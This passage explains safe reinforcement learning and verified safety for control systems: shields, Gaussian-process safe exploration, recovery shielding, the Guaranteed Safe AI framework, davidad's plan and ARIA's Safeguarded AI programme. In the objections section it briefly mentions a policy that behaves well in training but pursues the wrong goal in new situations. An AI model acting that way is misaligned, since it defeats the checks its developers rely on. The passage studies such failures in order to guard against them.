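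Walter and colleagues, like many others, assume such cases do not occur. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for them before deployment. They call a shield realizable if it can produce a safe action in every state, and they show how to verify this for continuous states and actions, even for safety rules that depend on the past, such as a rule against driving in loops.

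If the check fails, engineers can weaken the requirement. For a car, they might exclude collisions that other drivers cause, since no controller can prevent all of them. They also need a fallback for when the system leaves the safe set, such as braking, landing, or taking the least dangerous action. The fallback may reduce the damage, but the guarantee no longer applies.

### A correct filter with a wrong model

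In the earlier example, the cart is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, and the filter requires braking of at least 0.5 m/s². If the real brakes can manage only 0.5 m/s², rather than the 1 m/s² assumed in the model, the cart needs 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 metres to stop. It has only 3, so it will crash whatever the filter does.

At first, the filter commands 0.5 m/s² and the brakes deliver it. After one second the cart is 1.25 metres from the wall at 1.5 m/s, and the filter commands 0.92 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 0.5. After about 1.2 seconds h reaches zero, and from then on no command satisfies the barrier condition. The cart hits the wall at 1 m/s, two seconds after the start. Until h reached zero, every command satisfied the condition that the proof requires. The proof is correct, but it assumes stronger brakes than this cart has.

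Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee is always relative to its model. A shield can rule out every state that the model labels as a collision, but it cannot ensure that a camera system detects the obstacle. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the model can be much simpler than the real machine as long as it covers everything relevant that the machine might do. Engineers can look for behaviour that the model misses by comparing it with recordings of the machine.

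A filter that used h = x − v² to allow for the weaker brakes would have kept the cart safe if it had intervened early enough. At 2 m/s, the cart would then have to stay at least 4 metres from the wall even when its brakes work perfectly and 2 metres would be enough, unless it could measure their strength while driving.

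## Staying safe while the dynamics are still being learned

A cart can safely drive closer to a wall once it has measured its own braking strength. Suppose its engineers know only that full braking slows it by between 0.5 and 1 m/s². At 2 m/s, it must stay at least 4 metres from the wall, so it can test its brakes 10 metres away without risk. If the test shows 0.9 m/s², with an error of at most 0.05, full braking slows the cart by at least 0.85 m/s², and the required distance falls to about 2.35 metres.

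Safe exploration generalises this procedure. The learner starts with a set of states, or a policy, known to be safe. It acts only where doing so is safe under every model consistent with its data, uses the new measurements to rule out some of those models, and then enlarges the permitted set. The cart has only one unknown number, so a test in one state is informative about every state. If its braking varied with speed and position in an unknown way, a test in one state would be informative about another only if something limited how much the braking could change between them.

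### What a smoothness constant permits

Suppose the cart always begins full braking 4 metres from the wall, and an engineer wants to find the highest safe approach speed. The brakes slow the cart at 1 m/s², but the engineer does not know this. A run at speed v leaves a margin of 4 − v²/2 metres, and a negative margin means a collision. The first run, at 1 m/s, leaves 3.5 metres.

If the engineer knows that each extra metre per second reduces the margin by at most 5 metres, every speed up to 1 + 3.5/5 = 1.7 m/s is safe. A run at 1.7 m/s leaves a margin of about 2.6 metres, so speeds up to 2.2 m/s are also safe, and later runs extend the safe range to about 2.5 and then 2.7 m/s. The speeds approach the true limit of 2.83 m/s and never exceed it. The number 5 is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, valid for speeds up to 5 m/s.

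Now suppose the engineer uses a constant of 1. Runs at 0.8 and 1 m/s leave 3.68 and 3.5 metres, a loss of 0.9 metres per m/s, which is below the constant. After the run at 1 m/s, the method permits any speed up to 4.5 m/s. At that speed the cart hits the wall at 3.5 m/s. The only error was the constant, which was consistent with every measurement before the crash.

### Confidence bounds from Gaussian processes

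Most work on safe exploration uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts an unknown function from noisy measurements. At each point it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and larger elsewhere. A kernel function determines how closely the values at two points are related. The learner treats every function between μ − βσ and μ + βσ as plausible. A safety proof needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays within these bounds at every point and at every stage of learning.

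Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review several valid choices of β. The most common one for t measurements is roughly

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))),

where R bounds the spread of the noise and γ is the most information that the measurements could provide. B bounds the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates. This norm is larger for functions that are larger or vary more sharply than the kernel suggests. If the second term is 2 and the engineer assumes B = 1, then β is 3. If the true norm is 10, the theorem requires 12, so the engineer's bounds are only a quarter as wide as they should be.

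According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), engineers currently have no reliable way to derive B from what they usually know about a machine. Fiedler and colleagues studied SafeOpt, a popular algorithm from 2015 for tuning controllers safely. Every implementation they knew of replaced the valid β with a heuristic, usually the constant 2, which removes the safety guarantee. In their simulations, both this shortcut and a wrong value of B led to safety violations.

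One remedy is to estimate the norm from data. The function fitted to the measurements tends to have a smaller norm than the true function, so a safe estimate has to be deliberately high. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm that uses such an over-estimate. But too high an estimate can stop exploration, as *PACSBO* (2024) points out. Also, no finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow spike between them without a further assumption.

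Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, LoSBO, decides what is safe using a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise rather than an RKHS norm. The calculation is much like the one for the cart. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next. Engineers can sometimes get a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulator. The guarantee no longer holds if the constant is wrong, but a Lipschitz constant is easier to check than an RKHS norm.

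### The first method for learned dynamics

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, combined Gaussian processes with Lyapunov functions to learn a policy safely. Their method needs a rough model of the machine, a Lyapunov function V and a policy that stabilises the machine in some small region. It then repeats four steps:

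1. Fit a Gaussian process to the errors of the rough model, and compute an upper bound on V after each possible action.
2. Adjust the policy, and find the largest region V ≤ c in which this upper bound is below the current value of V. The method checks a grid of states and requires an extra decrease, based on Lipschitz constants, to cover the states in between.
3. Among the actions that certainly keep the machine in the region, choose the one whose outcome is most uncertain.
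4. Take that action, record the result and return to the current policy.

The main theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, valid Lipschitz constants and a calibrated model. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every region the method computes is safe under that round's policy, so the machine never leaves it. A second theorem also assumes that B is known and measurement noise is limited. It shows that an idealised version of the method eventually explores at least as much as a learner that starts from the same safe set and already knows, to within a chosen error, how its actions affect V.

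Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with too little torque to recover once it leans too far. The rough model had too little mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

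The experiment fixed β at 2 because the β from the theory gave bounds too cautious for efficient learning. As a result, the bounds hold with high probability at each state separately but not at all states together. A normally distributed value lies more than two standard deviations above its mean 2.3 percent of the time. If the errors at 100 states were independent, at least one would exceed its bound about 90 percent of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are closely correlated, so the real risk is lower, but the proof no longer puts a limit on it.

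A NIPS reviewer of *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) recommended acceptance but warned that the running time could be exponential in the number of dimensions. The reason is the method's grid, which Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

### Replacing all plausible models with a sample

Without a grid, a learner could search for the plausible model under which a policy does worst, but that search is generally intractable. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw M complete dynamics functions at random from the Gaussian process and accept a policy only if its expected cost stays below a tightened limit under all M.

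If M is large enough, at least one sample is probably within some small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The policy's expected cost under that sample differs from its true expected cost by at most

Δ = ζ√n · T²C/σ,

where n is the number of state variables, T the number of steps in an episode, C the largest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the random disturbances. If the real limit is d, requiring a cost of at most d − Δ under every sample therefore keeps the true cost within d.

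The safety theorem assumes Gaussian disturbances, a known bound B on the errors of the initial model, and at least one policy that stays within the cost limit by a margin under every model allowed at the start. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy used during training then satisfies the limit. The limit applies to expected cost, so individual runs may exceed it. A second theorem shows that training ends after finitely many episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those connected to the starting policies by a continuous path of safe policies.

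The number of samples that guarantees a close match is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where exp(−φ(ζ)) is the chance that a random function from the process, centred on zero, stays within ζ of zero. With B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, two state variables require about 66,000 samples and four require about 1.5 billion. A realistic φ may be much larger. With n = 2, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, keeping Δ below 1 requires ζ to be about 0.000007, and few random functions stay that close to zero.

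Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments and describe the formula as a conservative worst case. In their main experiments, they also drew a new random prediction at every step instead of following one sampled function through the run, and their planner discouraged violations with a fixed penalty. The theorem does not cover either choice. The method still had no violations in five training runs each on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole, while a version that checked only the average model violated the limit on both tasks. The method also had no violations in a separate comparison that drew samples as the theory prescribes.

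For larger systems, the team replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. They tested this version on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind an obstacle, making 60 decisions per second from 45 inputs. They first trained the networks on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but slow policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes in each of three runs. Its average collision cost stayed within a limit that allowed light contact, and was lower than that of a version that used only the networks' average. Vignola and colleagues state that the neural-network version "does not inherit the GP theorems". Five networks trained on the same data can all make the same error, as paired critics can.

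### Recovery with a learned model

A limit on expected cost allows occasional crashes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead limits the probability of any violation during an episode. Its shield works like the backup-policy filters for known models, but it simulates with a Gaussian process learned during training, so it predicts a range of possible states at each step. The shield accepts an action if every range stays within the safety limits and the last one lies inside a control-invariant set.

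Random simulation would be slow here, because showing with 99 percent confidence that the risk of an action is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 460,000 runs without a failure for every decision. Goodall and Belardinelli instead use formulas to calculate the mean and spread of each cloud, and treat it as an ellipsoid.

One theorem proves that if the risk at each step is at most εₜ, the risk over the whole episode is at most the sum of the εₜ, whatever the learned policy does. It assumes that the backup policy and its invariant set are given. A second theorem shows that the ellipsoids limit the risk at each step, assuming that the Gaussian process is calibrated and that the clouds are close enough to normal distributions to ignore the difference. The implementation also uses a sparse approximation to the Gaussian process, because the exact calculation grows with the cube of the amount of data.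 The ellipsoids are also too small, because their size comes from the formula for a single variable. For a risk of 0.001 percent, a four-dimensional ellipsoid of that size misses about 0.1 percent of a normal distribution.

The table shows average returns at the end of training on four of the ten simulated tasks, with the share of safe episodes in brackets. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup policy, so the comparison favours the shield.

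| Task | Gaussian process shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole, target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Obstacle course, second version | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| One-legged hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield had no violations by the end of training on any of the ten tasks, but it had some early on, before the model was calibrated, so the guarantee began only after the riskiest period of learning. On the hopper, with 11 observed variables, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, and the hopper collected the full reward for staying upright and none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup policy and its small invariant set.

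### Rules that depend on the past

Some safety rules concern a sequence of events, such as "after picking up a diver, return to the surface within 30 steps". Such a rule is a regular safety property if a machine with finitely many internal states can detect every violation. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends recovery-based shielding to these properties by adding the machine's state to the system's own. It also learns its backup policy instead of assuming one is given.

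The proofs cover only finitely many states and actions, and they assume a known horizon within which any unacceptable risk shows up. This assumption avoids the impossibility result for unlimited horizons. RECREG has three modes, which differ in how much they know about the transition probabilities:

- If the probabilities are known, the shield is safe from the first step.
- If the learner estimates them by counting, the guarantee begins once it has tried every action in every state often enough.
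- If the learner estimates the risk directly, without a model, the guarantee holds only once its estimates have converged.

In the second mode, the number of trials required for each action in each state is on the order of (H/ε)² multiplied by the number of states, where H is the horizon and ε is the permitted estimation error. For H = 100, ε = 0.01 and 1,000 states, that is about 100 billion trials. The requirement also covers the dangerous actions that the shield is supposed to prevent. In small simulated tasks, the method nearly always reached its target safety probability with far less data, and most of the shortfalls occurred in the larger state spaces.

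### Shields based on neural world models

For camera images, RECREG uses DreamerV3, a neural world model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. The proofs for finite systems apply only if these predictions are accurate enough. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) calculates how accurate they have to be. Its method, approximate model-based shielding, simulates many short futures in the world model. If too large a share of them contain a violation, a learned backup policy takes over.

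The theorem requires (2/ε²) log(2/δ) simulated futures to estimate the probability of a violation within n steps to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ. It also requires the KL divergence between the true and predicted next-state distributions to be at most ε²/(2n²) at every state. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's predicted probability of any event in one step is then off by at most ε/(2n). Over n steps these errors add up to at most ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for the sampling error.

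For n = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, about 3,000 simulated futures are enough, and a graphics processor can run them in parallel. The limit on the KL divergence is about 0.000003. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, the predicted mean may be off by at most 0.25 percent of a standard deviation. Simulating more futures cannot make up for a larger error, because they all come from the same wrong model. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption that the model is this accurate "quite strong" and note that it may hold only after the learner has explored the whole state space. Accuracy in the states that matter for safety might be enough, but a learner that avoids danger has little data from those states. When the backup policy takes over, safety also depends on whether its training has converged.

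In tests on Safety Gym with camera images, the shield reduced violations by only about half. The table compares the shield plus a penalty for unsafe behaviour to a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Violations in training, shield | Violations in training, Lagrangian | Final return, shield | Final return, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
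| Point Goal 2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car Goal 1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

### Whether model-free learning can match these guarantees

A learner can stay safe during training without modelling the dynamics. The engineer who raised the cart's speed never estimated its braking strength, only how the margin depended on the speed. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) does the same for robot controllers. It uses a Gaussian process to learn how the measured safety of a whole run depends on a few controller settings. With high probability, every setting it tries is safe. This guarantee requires the engineer to supply a safe initial setting, a bound on the RKHS norm and a limit on the noise. LoSBO needs a Lipschitz constant instead of the norm bound.

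This kind of guarantee is comparable to those for learned dynamics, but Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the resulting policy is specific to one task and that the machine has to return to its starting conditions before every trial. The number of settings is also an obstacle. SafeOpt and LoSBO search a grid of settings. A later variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid, but Fiedler and colleagues recommend it only for moderately many dimensions, and a policy network has thousands or millions of weights.

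Such a network may not have a useful smoothness constant either. In Wang, Herbert and Gao's example of an unstable policy, the cost of the first 20 steps rises very steeply with the policy's offset. As a result, a learner with a remaining safety margin of 1 could change the offset by only about a millionth between trials. The method therefore requires a starting controller that already stabilises the machine, and it can adjust that controller only within a range where small changes have small effects.

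## Proposals that pair an untrusted solver with a trusted verifier

Mandal and colleagues' guarantee for the spacecraft controller comes from the final check, not from training. If training had gone wrong, the verifier would have rejected the result. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same arrangement for AI systems in general, including self-driving cars, household robots and medical advisers.

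### Three components

By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

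For the cart, the world model is its equation of motion with a range of possible braking strengths, and the specification is that x never drops below zero. If engineers have no probabilities for the values in that range, the verifier has to show that the cart is safe for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting one.

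The framework is "agnostic" about how developers produced the AI system. If the verifier shows that a policy meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if the policy came from a critic whose estimates were 23 times too high, or from a training run that stopped far short of the optimum. A poor solver may still produce policies that fail the check, or that are safe but too irregular for the verifier to prove it. Policies that pass may also do the task badly, unless the specification covers performance too.

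This approach shifts the difficulty to the three components. Engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance, but Dalrymple and colleagues' household robot must ensure that no harm comes to humans, and "harm" is hard to define formally. A measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for it. A specification is sometimes easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. For example, the distance between a car and a pedestrian is easy to define, although nobody can formally define what counts as recognising a pedestrian correctly.

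### Eleven levels of verification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the evidence they provide. The last column of the table gives a likely example of each level, but Dalrymple and colleagues did not classify these examples.

| Level | What the verifier provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | A high average return |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests | A few trials on a real robot |
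| 2 | A standard set of tests | Safety Gym scores |
| 3 | Randomised tests from a template | Trials from random starting poses |
| 4 | An automated search that adapts to the system's responses | Choosing poses with a failure predictor |
| 5 | A search that also uses the system's internal states | Gradient search for violations |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | Importance sampling |
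| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined | Importance sampling guided by gradients |
| 8 | A formula for how much remains unchecked after a finite time | Branch and bound, stopped early |
| 9 | A bound that the true failure probability cannot exceed | A supermartingale certificate or closed-loop proof |
| 10 | A level 9 proof that people can read and check | The algebra for the cart |

They consider level 8 the minimum for strong guarantees. A search at level 4 or 5 that finds no failures may have looked in the wrong places. Levels 6 and 7 promise full coverage only in the limit, so an engineer who stops after a week doesn't know how much is left. Suppose instead that branch and bound has proved safety for 99 percent of the starting states when time runs out. Any failure must begin in the remaining 1 percent, and the engineer can forbid the machine to start there. (Their definition of a guaranteed safe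 system is looser, because it also accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit.)

The 3/N rule for clean trials is hard to place on this scale because it gives a definite limit after finitely many trials, but only at a chosen confidence level and under the conditions tested. Dalrymple and colleagues treat a million miles of safe driving as empirical evidence, and point out that this evidence could stop being valid if human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars.

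At level 9, a bound may be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) illustrates this with a counter that starts at 10 and at each step rises by 1 with probability 0.51 or falls by 1 with probability 0.49. The chance that it reaches 0 is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 67 percent. Their certificate sets a ceiling, bounds the chance that the counter ever hits it, and proves that the counter cannot stay between 0 and the ceiling forever. A counter that never hits the ceiling must therefore reach 0. With a ceiling of 50, this proves that the chance of reaching 0 is at least 62 percent, and with a ceiling of 100, at least about 66 percent. They tested their algorithm, which can also construct a control policy together with its certificate, on several systems with infinitely many states.

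Formal proofs do not need level 10, because a person who trusts the program that checks a proof does not have to understand the proof itself. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a program can be a few hundred lines long.

### How model errors add up

A proof at level 9 or 10 still describes only the model. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the real system meets the specification with probability at least

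(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The proof covers every run in which the model is right at every step. If the chance of a model error at each step is at most ε, given no earlier errors, the chance of n correct steps in a row is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in 200 seconds. To guarantee a 99 percent chance of no model errors over that period, ε must be at most about one in a million. For an hour, it must be at most about one in 18 million.

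The real probability may be much higher, because many model errors are harmless. But the formula requires the limit on ε to hold at every step, whatever happened earlier in the run. If ε is only an average over many runs, each run of 10,000 steps could contain exactly one error, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Measuring ε takes a lot of data. By the 3/N rule, three million independent transitions that all agree with the model support a limit of one in a million. That is as much data as 300 clean runs of 10,000 steps, which would support the same 99 percent directly, without a model or a proof. But the model's data remain useful when the policy changes, provided the new policy stays within the conditions the data cover. Training can break this condition, because a policy that learns inside the model will favour actions that are more dangerous than the model predicts, just as an actor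 favours actions whose value its critic overestimates. The error rate under that policy could be much higher than in the recorded data.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the possible objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. The second is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate models must be possible. That does not show that people could read or check such a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that for human behaviour there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The third is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit. This is true, but trials on the real machine need fewer assumptions about its dynamics.

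### Davidad's plan

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published an earlier and more ambitious plan in December 2022. In davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the goal is an AI system powerful enough to help protect the world from dangerous AI until researchers find a more lasting solution. The main steps are as follows:

1. AI systems help people write a formal world model, and people review it piece by piece.
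2. The people affected express their requirements in the model's language, mostly as limits on harm.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy inside the model. A verified simulator searches for ways the current policy could go wrong and supplies them as training cases.
4. A model checker, a program that proves statements about every run a model allows, bounds how well the policy meets the requirements.
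5. If the reviewers approve, the policy operates for a limited time and delegates detailed work to narrower policies.

The fourth step relies on what davidad calls the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that developers could learn to train policies whose performance a formally verified algorithm can bound with high confidence, and could do so soon enough for the plan to be worth adopting. AI would speed up the checker but could not make its results wrong. In branch and bound, for example, a neural network could suggest which part of the problem to split next. A bad suggestion would lengthen the search but could not produce a false bound.

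In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie cite rapid progress in verification as support for the hypothesis. They report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But methods have handled networks that large only when checking single decisions, and closed-loop tools still work with about a thousand neurons at most. Kolly and Segerie also wrote that model checking for reinforcement learning was limited to simple environments, and that they were unsure whether it could scale up within a few years.

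### Objections and replies

One objection in the online discussion of the two posts was that a policy might behave well in training but pursue the wrong goal in new situations. Davidad replied that a model checker could rule out the bad behaviour whatever its cause, as long as the specification covers it. Another objection was that a useful network will always be too large for people to understand. Davidad replied that people need to understand only the world model and the checker, because the checker examines the whole network.

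People are also bad at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. Davidad answered that informal judgement is inconsistent too, and that the specification only needs to rule out the worst outcomes. Kolly and Segerie give his example of protecting someone's hearing, which can be done by limiting sound to 80 decibels, without understanding music. One number is enough to describe the danger in that case, but it is much less clear that a short list of limits would be enough for a system with great influence over the world.

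The world model drew the strongest doubts. Davidad expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, but a later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found this very implausible. The reviewer also doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, a task they considered the minimum for useful AI. Another commenter asked whether the model would have to include every undiscovered security flaw in the computers involved. Davidad's general defence was that if any of the plan's hypotheses were false, developers would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. Small prototypes could test this, but one of the post's authors later called the complete lack of them the "number one concern".

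Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, also objects that training a policy first and verifying it afterwards is brittle when the environment keeps changing. In one example, a delivery robot discovers a rarely used shortcut through a warehouse. Its learned model predicts that the route is safe because the data contain no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes to verify during learning, keep estimating the model's error, and treat such routes as uncertified. The proposal is a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that existing estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed.

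### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. One of the programme's original aims was to use AI in physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees, but it has since moved away from that aim.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand of machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities without this research. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, according to its programme overview, *Safeguarded AI*. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and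 hardware are secure. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains a technical adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme still hopes to work on physical systems later. Ammann describes one design in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are certified together, much like a safety filter. Software is easier to start with because the verifier can examine the program itself, whereas a model of a walking robot has to approximate the ground.

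By early December 2026, ARIA had not reported a finished demonstration of the full scheme on a control task. Its most prominently featured application is in pharmaceutical supply chains. The team working on it has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models, and is still working with companies to build and test its tools. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that a value function in reinforcement learning can itself serve as a certificate. This holds for any policy that meets its specification with probability one, given a suitable reward and some conditions on how quickly the policy succeeds. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who wrote the paper with three co-authors, lead two of the projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*.

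Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charging dock forever, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step at the dock and 0 elsewhere. Its value V can then be at most 1/(1 − γ), so W = 1/(1 − γ) − V is never negative. If the robot needs at most H steps on average to reach the dock from any state, then at every step away from the dock W falls on average by at least

(1 − γ)γ^(H−1).

W cannot fall forever, so the robot returns to the dock with probability one. For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the guaranteed fall is about 0.0037 per step, although W can be as large as 100.

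This theorem holds for the exact value function. Abate and colleagues tested their theory on a small grid world, where they could solve the Bellman equation exactly. A learned value function is guaranteed to keep the property only if its error is below about 0.0018 at every state, and every critic that Lin and colleagues measured was far less accurate than that. A verifier could still check the learned function directly, like any other learned certificate.
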